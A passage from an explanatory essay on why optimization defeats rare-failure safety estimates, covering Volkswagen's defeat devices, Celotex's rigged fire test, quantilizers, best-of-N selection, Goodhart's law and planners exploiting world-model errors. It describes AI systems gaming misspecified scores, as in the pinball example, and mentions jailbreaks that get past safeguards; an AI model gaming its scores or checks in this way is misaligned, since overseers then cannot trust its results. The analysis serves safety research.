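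The hazard from drug-resistant bacteria depends on the design of the treatment, since a different drug would have favoured different survivors. The feedback is whether each bacterium survives. Nothing steers the bacteria away from useless variants in advance, so the search takes an enormous number of trials. If doctors switch to a new drug, selection starts again on that one. The bacteria gain when the treatment fails, because they survive, but they gain nothing from the patient's death.

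An engineer could correctly measure how often a drug failed in its first year, but the failure rate may then rise as doctors use the drug.

### Volkswagen and the published test

The United States tightened its limits on nitrogen oxides from cars, with full compliance due for the 2007 model year. Regulators tested cars on laboratory rollers, using fixed, published driving patterns called *drive cycles* that every model had to follow. A drive cycle is a small design basis because it specifies the driving for which the manufacturer must show that the car meets the limits.

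Volkswagen's plea agreement with the US Department of Justice describes how the company used this information. In 2006 its supervisors realised that they could not build a diesel engine that would both meet the new limits and attract enough American buyers. Their engineers wrote software that recognised the drive cycles and ran the car in a mode that met the standard during a test. On the road the car switched to another mode, in which it sometimes emitted 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as the standard allowed.

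Every fixed test leaves out some kinds of driving, and an honestly built car might pollute somewhat more in those conditions. Volkswagen's engineers used software that detected when a car was being tested and fully ran its emissions controls only then.

The engineers also improved the switch after parts began to fail in customers' cars in 2012. They suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system, so they changed the software to start in road mode and enter test mode only when it detected a test. They also activated a function that checked the angle of the steering wheel, because nobody turns the wheel during a test on rollers. Volkswagen installed the new version in cars already on the road and told regulators and customers that it was an improvement.

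In March 2014 some Volkswagen employees learned the results of a West Virginia University study of emissions on the open road. Two of the three cars tested had exceeded the test limit by factors of up to about 40. California's regulator asked increasingly specific questions. Volkswagen's staff blamed driving patterns and technical problems, and offered repairs without revealing the purpose of the cars' software. The concealment ended in August 2015, when an employee disobeyed instructions and told the regulator that some cars treated their exhaust differently during tests on rollers than on the road. The company had sold about 585,000 of the affected cars in the United States. The Department of Justice's *US v. Volkswagen* page records a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

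Four of the five questions are easy to answer. The hazard depended on the design of the test, and Volkswagen got feedback from real cars, knew the drive cycles, and changed its approach when regulators started to look. The fifth is harder because the company did not gain from the pollution itself. On its larger engines, the software used less of the urea solution that cleans the exhaust, which allowed a smaller tank, more luggage space and longer intervals between services. If a clean engine had offered the same advantages at the same price, Volkswagen would have had no reason to cheat.

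Volkswagen was a strategic attacker of the emissions test, because it wanted the test to give the wrong answer and lied to keep that answer in place. Toward the air it was only an optimizer, since polluting it was not the goal. Wiener would probably not have been surprised, because he counted corporations among the machines, made of "flesh and blood", that may carry out a wish in a way nobody should want. Cheaper clean engines would weaken a manufacturer's motive for cheating, but nothing comparable would satisfy someone who wanted to poison the air.

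### Boards in front of the sensors

On 14 June 2017 a fire spread over the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) examines how manufacturers had tested and sold the materials used in the tower's walls. The fire spread quickly mainly because the aluminium cladding panels, made by Arconic, had a plastic core. Foam insulation behind the panels, most of it made by Celotex, also contributed.

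Celotex wanted to sell insulation for buildings over 18 metres tall, which required passing a fire test on a large sample of wall. Temperature sensors at a set height must not get too hot. The sample failed in February 2014. One of the staff involved took this to mean that no realistic wall containing the product could pass.

Celotex's staff then discussed how to make sure they passed the next test. They chose thicker cladding panels and narrower gaps between them. They also put boards of magnesium oxide, which does not burn, at the height of the sensors and covered the boards with thinner panels so that the surface would look continuous. The sample passed in May 2014. Drawings that Celotex commissioned afterwards did not show the boards. The inquiry concluded that the company had set out to manipulate the design and that the test house's officer in charge knew about the boards, though he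 denied knowing.

The Comet's fatigue test had also used a specimen that was better than the product, but by accident, and once engineers understood why, they could test an unstretched fuselage. Celotex's specimen was better where the sensors were because people had read the rules and put the boards there. A rule against magnesium oxide boards would have left the company free to try even thicker panels or something else.

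The search was also very short. Bacteria may need billions of trials to find a way past a drug, but Celotex needed one failed test and some discussions, because its staff knew what the sensors measured and how to keep them cool. Like Volkswagen, Celotex was a strategic attacker of the test but an optimizer in relation to the harm, because it gained from passing the test and had nothing to gain from a fire.

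Arconic's conduct was less ingenious. In 1997 it obtained a good fire rating for one type of panel, and it later sold another type with a different core and coating. In 2006 its British sales representative told colleagues that the company had been giving customers certificates for the wrong product to see whether that would keep them happy.

### Opponents inside the supply chain

Vehicle regulators and fire laboratories work in safety engineering to prevent harm from exhaust fumes and accidental fires, which do not change in response to the tests. But they rely on evidence from companies that want to pass and can search for weaknesses in the tests.

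Several firms may take part in the search. IAV, an engineering company half owned by Volkswagen, admitted in its own plea agreement with the Department of Justice that it had helped design and calibrate the defeat devices. The inspector may also help. According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, the test house had grown too close to its customers and had put its finances ahead of its independence.

Two scandals can't show how common this is. When a manipulation succeeds, the record looks like an ordinary pass, so a count of known cases will be too low. Manipulation also has milder forms that involve no fraud, such as asking for another study when the first estimate would be expensive to act on, as TEPCO did.

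A guarantee for an AI system could go wrong in the same way. A developer might try ten world models, find that its product fails under nine of them, and submit the proof for the tenth. The guarantee could fail even if each step of the proof is correct and nobody involved wants an accident. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for evidence that others can audit, which would help as long as the auditors also see the nine failures.

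The table gives the usual answers for each kind of source.

| | Indifferent source | Adapting source | Optimizer | Strategic attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Tsunami | Bacteria under antibiotics | A robot's route planner | The bank-card thief |
| Does the hazard depend on the design? | Not on where it is weak | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it get feedback from the real system? | No | Yes, by surviving or dying | Sometimes; a planner may use only its model | Usually |
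| Does it know the model? | No | No | Yes, it uses the model to score plans | Often |
| Does it change after a repair? | No | Yes, over generations | Yes, when it runs again | Yes, and it may prepare in advance |
| Does it gain from the failure itself? | No | Yes, without aiming at it | No, only from its score | Yes |

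## Why a rare failure stays rare under chance but not under search

If one plan in a million leads to a failure, a system that picks plans at random will fail about once in a million choices, however long it runs. A system that searches for high-scoring plans may fail far more often.

### A small chance of error at every step

Dalrymple and colleagues give the basic calculation in a footnote. Suppose a world model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, and somebody has proved that a policy is safe for $n$ steps relative to the model. Then the policy is safe in the real world with probability at least

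$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

The proof covers every run in which the model is right at every step. The model is right at the first step with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, and at each later step with at least the same probability if it has been right so far. Multiplying these lower bounds gives the formula. The true chance of safety may be higher, because a wrong prediction often does no harm.

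If $\varepsilon$ is 0.00001 and the cleaning robot makes 10,000 moves, the formula gives $0.99999^{10{,}000}$, or about 90%. This is the return-period calculation for floods, with moves instead of years. But if the robot's policy steers it into places where $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the result falls to $0.999^{10{,}000}$, or about 0.005%. The robot would have to stop after 105 moves to keep the result at 90%.

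Both values of $\varepsilon$ can be correct for the same robot and the same model, because the error rate depends on where the robot goes. Suppose 1% of the floor tiles are polished, and the model is wrong about one move in a thousand on those tiles and never wrong elsewhere. Engineers who let the robot wander evenly over the floor will measure an error rate of $0.01 \times 0.001 = 0.00001$. Then they switch on a planner, which picks the highest-scoring routes, and those routes stay on the polished tiles. The robot now spends all its time there, so the error rate rises to 0.001.

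They had an *average bound*, a limit on model error that holds over the situations met in ordinary operation. A *uniform bound* holds in every situation that any allowed plan can reach. The footnote's "at most" requires a uniform bound, which is 0.001 in this example. With that value, the formula is true of every policy but guarantees only 0.005%. Using the average of 0.00001 raises the guarantee to 90%, but it is then false for the policy the planner chose.

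Counting errors in ordinary operation can only give an average bound. For a uniform bound, engineers need an argument that covers situations they have never observed, such as one based on a physical limit on how far a robot can slide. Dalrymple and colleagues add that powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations, so developers should assume that conditions will drift from those of the test.

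### How far a policy strays from its test data

The polished tiles made up 1% of the test and 100% of the planned route, a ratio of 100, which is also the ratio between the two error rates. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general result of this kind. In their setting, engineers collect data on a machine, fit a model to the data and compute the policy that costs least according to the model. Let $\nu(s,a)$ be the share of the data that comes from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $D_\pi(s,a)$ be the share of its time that a policy $\pi$ spends doing so. The mismatch between policy and data is the largest ratio

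$$c_\pi = \max_{s,a} \frac{D_\pi(s,a)}{\nu(s,a)}.$$

The real cost $J$ of the planned policy $\hat\pi$, compared with that of any other policy $\pi'$, then satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi') + \varepsilon_{\text{plan}} + \frac{c_{\hat\pi} + c_{\pi'}}{2}\, H\, \varepsilon.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the model's average error over the data, and $\varepsilon_{\text{plan}}$ is the amount by which $\pi'$ beats the planned policy inside the model, which is zero or less if the planned policy is optimal there. $H$ is a constant that depends on the range of costs and how far into the future they count. Ross and Bagnell show that the bound is tight, meaning that its two sides are equal in some cases, so a small average error can be multiplied by the full mismatch.

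Engineers can limit the mismatch by testing every state and action equally often. But if a machine has 1,000 states and ten possible actions in each, a policy that spends all its time on one combination still uses it 10,000 times as often as the tests did. If the data come only from the machine's usual operation, this ratio has no limit, because the planned policy may use combinations that never appear in the data.

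Ross and Bagnell's remedy is to keep testing where the policy goes. Half of each new batch of data comes from the original way of operating and half from running the current policy. The engineers then refit the model, plan again and repeat. This removes $c_{\hat\pi}$ from the guarantee. The method worked well for aerobatics with a simulated helicopter, where crashes do no harm. It is much less attractive for a robot in a nursery, where discovering an error could hurt a child.

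### Rare failures when nothing selects them

When situations in use and in the test come from the same distribution, the ratio is 1, and rare failures are fairly predictable. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies this case for language models, which developers test on hundreds or thousands of queries before releasing them to answer billions. The formula for floods also gives the chance of at least one harmful answer. If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing one, a test of 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of revealing the problem. A million queries have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure, and a billion will produce about a thousand, but the failure rate per query is the same as in the test.

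Jones and colleagues could forecast rare failures before seeing any. They measured the probability that each test query would draw out a harmful answer, rather than recording whether it did. They fitted a line to the ten highest probabilities, on a suitable scale, and extended it to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true risk.

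The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. In the misuse experiments, the simulated users wanted dangerous information but did not adapt their questions to the model's refusals. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that a failure is rare only relative to a particular distribution of inputs. It can become much more common if the inputs change by accident, or if people write *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards.

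Testers can also search for rare failures, provided they correct for the search when they estimate how often those failures happen. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) repeatedly pause a language model partway through its answers and draw more samples from the partial answers that seem most likely to end in the rare failure. They weight the results to correct for this oversampling, so they can still estimate how often the failure happens in ordinary use. This takes fewer samples than waiting for the failure to occur. An attacker could steer the model in the same way and would have no reason to apply the weights.

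### Picking the best of N plans

One of the simplest searches is to draw $N$ plans at random and keep the one with the highest score. Computer scientists call this *best-of-N*, and developers often use it to improve the answers of language models. If a random plan is a failing one with probability $p$, the chosen plan can fail only if at least one of the $N$ plans does. So the probability of choosing a failing plan is at most

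$$1-(1-p)^N \le Np.$$

Picking the best of $N$ random plans raises the probability of getting any given kind of plan by a factor of at most $N$. If one random plan in a million fails, the best of 1,000 plans fails at most about one time in 1,000, and the best of a million fails at most about 63% of the time.

Whether selection comes near this limit depends on how the failing plans score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probability of choosing a plan $y$ when no two plans have the same score:

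$$F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N,$$

where $F(y)$ is the probability that a random plan scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores lower. A one-in-a-million plan at the top of the ranking becomes almost ten times as likely under best-of-10. In the middle of the ranking, the same plan becomes about fifty times less likely. At the bottom it practically disappears, since it wins only if all ten draws happen to be that plan. Selection makes a system safer if the score punishes failure. The danger comes from failures that the score overlooks or rewards.

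A score can be accurate on average and still rate a few failures highly. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is worthless but gets a perfect score of 1, and every other answer gets a correct score below 1. The average squared error is 0.0001. Picking the highest-scoring of 100 random answers yields a worthless one about 1% of the time, but picking from 10,000 does so 63% of the time.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses this problem for any score whose average squared error over random answers is $\varepsilon^2$. More draws provide more good answers, and the loss from having too few falls roughly as $1/N$. But more draws also include more answers that the score overrates, and the loss from choosing those grows in the worst case as $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$. With $\varepsilon^2 = 0.0001$ and ignoring constants, this worst-case loss is 0.1 at $N = 100$ and 1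 at $N = 10{,}000$, which is the whole range of a score from 0 to 1. In an experiment with school mathematics problems, a language model's accuracy first rose with $N$ and then fell, even though the scores of the chosen answers stayed high.

### Quantilizers and their base distribution

*New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes Jessica Taylor's method for fixing the amount of selection in advance. A *quantilizer* starts from a *base distribution* over plans, for example one that gives each plan the probability that a human would carry it out. It ranks the plans by score, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the distribution and picks at random from what remains. With $q = 1$ it imitates the base distribution, and as $q$ approaches 0 it becomes an optimizer that picks the best plan in the base distribution.

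A quantilizer discards all but the top-scoring fraction $q of the base distribution, which makes each remaining plan $1/q$ times as likely. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's result that no plan's probability can rise by more than this factor. With $q = 0.001$, a one-in-a-million failure therefore happens at most once in 1,000 choices on average, even if every failing plan has a top score. With $q = 0.000001$, the limit rises to 1 and gives no protection, because the failing plans could be exactly the top millionth, and the quantilizer would then choose one every time. The same factor limits expected cost, which is at most 10 times that of the base distribution for a 0.1-quantilizer and at most 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer.

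Taylor also proved that, without more knowledge of where the harm lies, no other method gets a higher expected score for the same worst-case expected harm. The essay *When to use quantilization* explains why. If a method gives some plan much more probability than the base distribution does, all the hidden harm could come from that plan. A common compromise, maximizing a score minus a penalty for unusual plans, has this problem because the planner still tends to settle on one plan. If the range of plans is continuous, any single plan has a base probability of zero, so the ratio of the planner's probability to the base probability is infinite.

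The bound depends on "one in a million" being the true failure rate of plans drawn from the base distribution, which somebody must measure or prove. In Carey's version, where the plans come from human demonstrations, people may leave a requirement out of the score as long as they mostly respect it in what they do. For example, the score can omit pedestrians if the drivers avoid hitting them. The quantilizer must also never use a plan from outside the base distribution, because a limit of $1/q$ times an unknown probability guarantees nothing.

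The base distribution is often a learned model, which may fail more often than the people it imitates. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that a careful imitator in an unfamiliar situation can't rule out actions that the trusted person would never take. If it gives such an action a probability of one in 1,000, a 0.001-quantilizer might take that action every time. This would still satisfy the bound relative to the imitator, even though the trusted person's rate was zero. More data help only slowly, because new situations keep arising. Cohen and colleagues give the example of self-driving car developers, who have enormous datasets and still meet unprecedented road conditions all the time.

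The factor multiplies with each decision in a plan. If a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ makes ten decisions, a particular sequence of ten actions can become $10^{10}$ times as likely. MIRI acknowledged in its announcement that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions but assumes that costs are independent, which would exclude a harm that takes ten steps to prepare.

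Carey tested quantilizers on three simple simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a pinball game, a player can run up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three tasks, the optimizer got a high score but a poor true result, and the quantilizers did better. But a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation in only one task, which involved a hopping robot. In the other two, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The bound limits how much selection can hurt, but it doesn't guarantee that selection will help.

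### Why an average limit on change is not enough

Developers of language models usually limit selection in a different way. They penalize the *KL divergence* between the trained policy $\pi$ and the base policy $\pi_0$,

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_x \pi(x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)},$$

which is an average of the logarithm of the ratio between the two, whereas a quantilizer limits the largest ratio. A rare event can grow enormously without changing the average much. Let a policy behave like its base, except that it raises a one-in-a-million failure to one in 100. The failure is now 10,000 times as likely, and the divergence is only about 0.08. For best-of-2, which at most doubles the probability of anything, the limit on the divergence from Beirami and colleagues' formula, $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, is 0.19. So a developer who checked only the divergence could prefer the policy that is 10,000 times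 as dangerous.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives limits for a family of measures that runs from KL divergence towards the logarithm of the largest ratio. For best-of-N, these limits rise from the one for KL divergence to $\ln N$.

Under some conditions the gap has no limit. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if errors in the score are *heavy-tailed*, so that extreme values are not very rare, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence from the base and no real improvement over it. This does not happen if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. The scoring models they tested appeared to be light-tailed, so the theorem is more a warning about future scores than about the ones they tested.

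### The distance from noise to the nearest failure

Drawing plans at random and ranking them is an inefficient way to search. Someone who knows which changes lead towards a failure can make them directly, and geometry shows that the distance to a failure can be short.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, compared random and deliberate changes to images. An image is a list of numbers, so one can treat it as a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are numbers. Add independent *Gaussian* noise, which follows the bell curve, with standard deviation $s$ in each dimension, and suppose that the noisy image causes a failure with probability $\mu$, less than one half. A theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality then implies that at least half of the noisy points lie within a distance of

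$$-s\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

of a failure, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. For a failure rate of one in a million, this distance is $4.75s$. In 10,000 dimensions the noise itself has a length of about $s\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100s$. So from at least half of the noisy points, a further change about one twentieth as long as the noise is enough to cause a failure, if it goes in the right direction.

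The reason is easiest to see when the failures lie beyond a flat boundary, so that only movement in one direction matters. Random noise spreads its length over all 10,000 dimensions and typically moves the point by about $s$ in that direction. It moves the point $4.75s$ or more that way about one time in a million. An attacker can make the whole move in that direction. The theorem also shows that a flat boundary is the best shape for the defender. For any other shape with the same failure rate, the median distance from noisy points to a failure is the same or shorter.

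Making random failures rarer therefore helps little. If engineers reduce the rate from one in a million to one in a trillion, the distance grows only from $4.75s$ to $7.03s$. Increasing it to $50s$, half the length of the noise, would require a rate of about one in $10^{545}$.

The result requires Gaussian noise of the same scale in every dimension and uses straight-line distance. It also concerns the noisy points and doesn't determine how far the clean image at the centre is from a failure. If the boundary of the failure region is flat, the clean image is $4.75s$ from a failure too. But if the failures are all the points more than about $103.4s$ from the centre, noise of scale $s$ still causes a failure about one time in a million, and a typical noisy point is only about $3.4s$ from a failure, while the clean image is about $103.4s$ away.

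Real image classifiers were close to the flat case. Ford and colleagues took noisy images and searched for the nearest error by repeatedly nudging each image in the direction that pushed the classifier most strongly toward a mistake. For all five classifiers they tested, the distance to the nearest error was close to the theoretical maximum. Most clean images had errors about as near as they would be if the boundary were flat. For one clean image, 0.21% of random changes of length 2.2 made a classifier label it a frog, and a deliberate change of length 0.16 also caused an error.

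The searches from noisy images took 200 steps each. Two hundred random draws would find a one-in-a-million failure only about 0.02% of the time. So the factor-of-$N$ limit applies to searches that choose among random candidates, and a search that builds its candidates can find rare failures far more often with the same number of tries.

### Selection as a scale

Chance and unrestricted search are the ends of a scale, and a system's place on it depends on how much selection is involved. The table lists several ways of choosing a plan, the largest factor by which each can multiply a plan's probability, and the effect of that factor on a one-in-a-million failure.

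| Way of choosing | Largest factor | Failure rate, at most |
|---|---|---|
| One random plan | 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Best of 1,000, or 0.001-quantilizer | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.000001-quantilizer | 1,000,000 | No limit |
| Any plan at all, including ones outside the base distribution | Unlimited | No limit |

Selection can also build up over time. Suppose one bacterium in a million resists a drug, and each treatment kills 99.9% of the others. After one treatment, about one survivor in 1,000 is resistant. After two, about half are, and after three, nearly all are. Each round of selection is modest compared with a computer search, but the effects of successive rounds multiply.

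An engineer who can limit how much selection multiplies failures can still use failure rates. To keep failures below one in 1,000 when selection may multiply them by 10,000, the base rate must be below one in 10 million. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 30 million random trials without a failure, which takes a lot of computing but is possible for software that runs in a simulator. No number of random trials is enough against a saboteur who can choose any plan.

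## How planning inside a world model picks out its errors

A planner compares plans by the scores its world model predicts. Each score combines the plan's true worth with the model's error about that plan. A plan can therefore win because the model overrates it, even though the planner, unlike a saboteur, isn't aiming at failure. The scores alone aren't enough to tell whether a plan won for that reason or because it is good.

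### The winning plan's error

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies decisions in which analysts estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. In its simplest example, three options are each worth exactly zero. The estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, so no single estimate is biased. But the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so if an analyst takes it at face value, the chosen option will on average be worth 0.85 less than the analyst expected.

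The disappointment grows with the number of options. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the average highest value among $n$ such draws:

$$\left(0.2069\,\ln(\ln n) + 0.942\right)^4.$$

A planner that compares 1,000 equally good plans picks one whose score is, on average, about 3.2 standard deviations too high. For a million plans, the figure is about 4.9.

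Differences between the options' true values reduce the disappointment, though more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler (2007) report that a simulation error had understated the disappointment. When the true values of the three options are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22, and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. When they are three standard deviations apart, the average disappointment is 0.07 and the analyst picks the best option 98% of the time.

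Analysts can correct for the curse if they know how much true values and errors usually vary. Suppose the two are independent and normal, with variances $a$ and $b$. The best estimate of a plan's true value is then the average plus $a/(a+b)$ times the amount by which the plan's score exceeds the average. If the variances are equal, half of the winner's apparent advantage is real on average. This correction improves the forecast but doesn't change which plan is chosen, because shrinking every score toward the average by the same fraction doesn't change the ranking.

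The choice itself gets worse when the model scores some plans more accurately than others. Suppose 1,000 routes are equally good. The robot has often used 990 of them, and the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 0.1. The other ten cross a part of the building that the robot has rarely visited, and their errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest score averages about 0.3 among the 990 familiar routes and about 1.5 among the ten unfamiliar ones. The top-scoring route is therefore an unfamiliar one about 99% of the time.

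A planner with no hostile aim can therefore end up where its model is weakest. Scores vary more there, so unfamiliar routes get most of the best scores as well as most of the worst, and the planner keeps only the best. Shrinking unreliable scores toward the average more than reliable ones would mostly avoid the problem. But that requires a way to tell which scores are unreliable, and the model may not provide one in regions it doesn't cover.

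### Errors with heavy tails

When errors are normally distributed, very large ones almost never occur, so going from 1,000 plans to a million adds less than two standard deviations to the winner's error. The result is very different for a heavy-tailed distribution. The right-hand column below uses Pareto errors, shifted to average zero, for which the chance of a large error is roughly inversely proportional to the cube of its size.

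| Plans compared | Winner's average error, normal | Winner's average error, heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 standard deviations | 14 standard deviations |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 standard deviations | 155 standard deviations |

A large error in the chosen plan's score is not a disaster if the plan is also good. Kwa and colleagues proved when this holds for a planner that picks at random among all plans scoring above a threshold, assuming that errors are independent of true worth. If the errors are sufficiently light-tailed and true worth has no upper limit, raising the threshold raises the expected true worth without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, and much more so than true worth, the expected true worth falls back toward that of a random plan as the threshold rises, because a very high score is then almost certainly due to a very large error.

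These results are versions of *Goodhart's law*, which grew out of a remark that the economist Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975. Its best-known wording, popularised by Marilyn Strathern, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that the law's effects depend on the relation between error and true worth as well as on the tails. Let $G$ be the true worth of a plan, $\xi$ the error and $M = G + \xi$ the score. If $G$ and $\xi$ are normal with average zero, variances $a$ and $b$, and covariance $c$, then for a high threshold $m$

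$$E[G \mid M > m] \approx \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m.$$

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that true worth varies more than the error, which makes the fraction positive. In this case, which they call benign, selection keeps improving the true result even though score and worth become almost uncorrelated among the top plans.

Without that assumption, the fraction can be negative. If $a = 1$, $b = 9$ and $c = -2$, the errors are large and tend to be highest for the worst plans. The fraction is then $-1/6$, so each extra point of score lowers true worth by a sixth of a point on average. This happens even though the errors are normally distributed, so light tails protect a planner only if the model doesn't systematically overrate bad plans.

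The tails of an error distribution can also change once a system is in use. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) warns that recommendation systems may alter their users' habits, and that this feedback could produce heavy-tailed errors that were absent in testing.

### Which mistakes a planner selects

Whether an optimizer picks out an error in its model depends on how the error affects the ranking of plans.

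The model may overstate a benefit. Suppose the cleaning robot scores its routes by the dirt it expects to remove, and its model classifies a speckled rug as a very dirty floor. Routes over the rug get high scores, so the robot cleans the rug all day. Planning selects for this error and against the opposite one, in which the model classifies a dirty floor as clean. The opposite error usually leaves the floor dirty rather than causing an accident.

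The model may also omit a harm that comes with a benefit. The robot cleans more floor per minute at high speed, but it slides further when it stops. If the model leaves out the sliding, the fastest plans score highest, so the planner chooses top speed to clean more floor, and the robot slides further as a result. This resembles the example with the negative fraction, because the model overrates the fast plans most and they may be the worst.

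Harms of this kind are probably common, because most precautions require giving something up. Slowing down at a door takes time, and keeping some charge in the battery leaves less for cleaning. If the model omits the danger that a precaution guards against, the precaution appears to have no benefit, so the planner removes it. Volkswagen's engineers knew about the pollution, but they made a similar trade when they used less exhaust fluid to allow more luggage space.

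Finally, the model may omit a harm unrelated to the score. Suppose a loose lamp hangs over one tile in the corridor, and that tile is no dirtier than the others. Routes under the lamp don't score better or worse than other routes, so planning makes the robot no more likely to choose one. The robot passes under the lamp only by chance, so a failure rate measured on random routes still holds on average.

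But the failures may follow a different pattern. If one route in 1,000 passes under the lamp, a robot that picks a random route every day will pass under it about once in 1,000 days. A planner that settles on one route will pass under it every day or never. If a manufacturer puts the same planner into thousands of identical buildings, all the robots may take the same route.

A harm that is unrelated to a plan's score can also become related to it. If the family moves its dining table under the lamp, crumbs will collect there, and routes under the lamp will start to score well. An engineer who relies on a harm being unrelated to the score therefore has to check that this holds for the plans the system actually compares, and check again after the surroundings change.

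### When a model ranks two policies the wrong way round

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a general account of such failures. Let $J_m(\pi)$ be the total reward that a model predicts for a policy $\pi$, and $J_w(\pi)$ the total it would really earn. *Model exploitation* occurs when there are two policies with

$$J_m(\pi) > J_m(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_w(\pi') > J_w(\pi).$$

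Suppose the robot's model predicts that a fast policy will clean 10 rooms and a slow one 9. In reality, the slow policy does clean 9, but the fast one cleans only 4 because the robot keeps sliding into walls. The model is exploitable because a planner that relies on it picks the worse policy. If the model had predicted 15 rooms for the fast policy and 20 for the slow one, it would have been less accurate about both, but the planner would have picked the better policy.

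The main theorem is that exploitation is unavoidable when the set of allowed policies contains some policy along with every slight variation of it, such as turning left with a probability of 0.31 instead of 0.30. On any such set, two models are exploitable relative to each other unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them rates every policy the same. One of the two models can be the real world. The theorem covers systems with finitely many states and actions.

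A policy with two settings shows why. Let $x$ be the robot's speed and $y$ the number of times it goes over each tile. Near the current settings, suppose the model's predicted reward changes as $2x + y$, while the real reward changes as $x + 2y$. The model correctly predicts that increasing either setting raises the real reward. But if the planner raises $x$ by one and lowers $y$ by one, the predicted reward rises by 1 and the real reward falls by 1.

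In general, the reward in the model and the reward in the world each have a direction of steepest increase at every policy. If these directions differ anywhere, some small change to the policy raises the reward in the model but lowers it in the world, and the policies before and after that change form an exploitable pair. Avoiding such pairs requires the directions to match everywhere, and the paper proves that the model and the world then rank all policies identically.

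Restricting the planner to sensible policies doesn't help much. The theorem still applies to the set of all policies whose reward is within a small margin of the best possible, and to the set of policies that almost always take the same action in each situation. With a finite list of policies, a model can get the whole ranking right. Some ranking errors are also harmless, such as treating two unequal policies as equal, but the paper found no simple conditions for when a model with errors of this kind must exist.

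The theorem proves only that such a pair of policies exists, not that a planner will choose the worse one. The difference between the two could also be very small.

### The safe horizon

It is more useful for engineers to know whether the model can make a mistake that matters. The paper calls two models $\varepsilon$-exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than $\varepsilon$. It then works out how far ahead a planner can look before mistakes of that size become possible.

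Let the reward at each step lie between 0 and 1. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the probabilities that the model and the world give to any event at the next step. A planner usually counts later rewards for less, multiplying a reward $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. Its effective horizon is $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$, so $\gamma = 0.99$ gives a horizon of 100 steps. No $\varepsilon$-exploitation is possible if

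$$h < \sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}.$$

With a tolerance of 0.1 and a model error of 0.00001, the horizon can be about 100 steps (100.6 by the paper's exact formula). To plan 1,000 steps ahead, ten times as far, with the same tolerance, the planner needs a model error of 0.0000001, which is 100 times smaller.

The square comes from the *simulation lemma*, a result by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh that limits how far a policy's predicted reward can be from its real one. Over $h$ steps, the chance that the model and the world diverge is about $h\delta$. After they diverge, rewards on up to about $h$ steps may differ, so the model's error about any policy's total reward is at most about $h^2\delta$. If one policy's total reward is higher than another's by more than $\varepsilon$ in the model but lower by more than $\varepsilon$ in the world, the model's errors on the two policies must add up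 to more than $2\varepsilon$, so at least one must exceed $\varepsilon$. This is impossible if $h^2\delta$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$.

The paper shows that the exact limit is tight with an example that has two states, one that gives a reward of 1 at every step and a dead end that gives none. One command keeps the system in the good state, and another sends it to the dead end with probability $\delta$ at each step. The model swaps the two commands, so the planner always chooses the wrong one. With a horizon of 100 and $\delta = 0.00001$, this lowers the total reward from 100 to about 99.9.

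A loss of 0.1 out of 100 seems small, and many engineers would let the tolerated loss grow with the total. If they accept a loss of one part in 1,000 at any horizon, looking 1,000 steps ahead requires an error of at most 0.000001, only ten times smaller than before.

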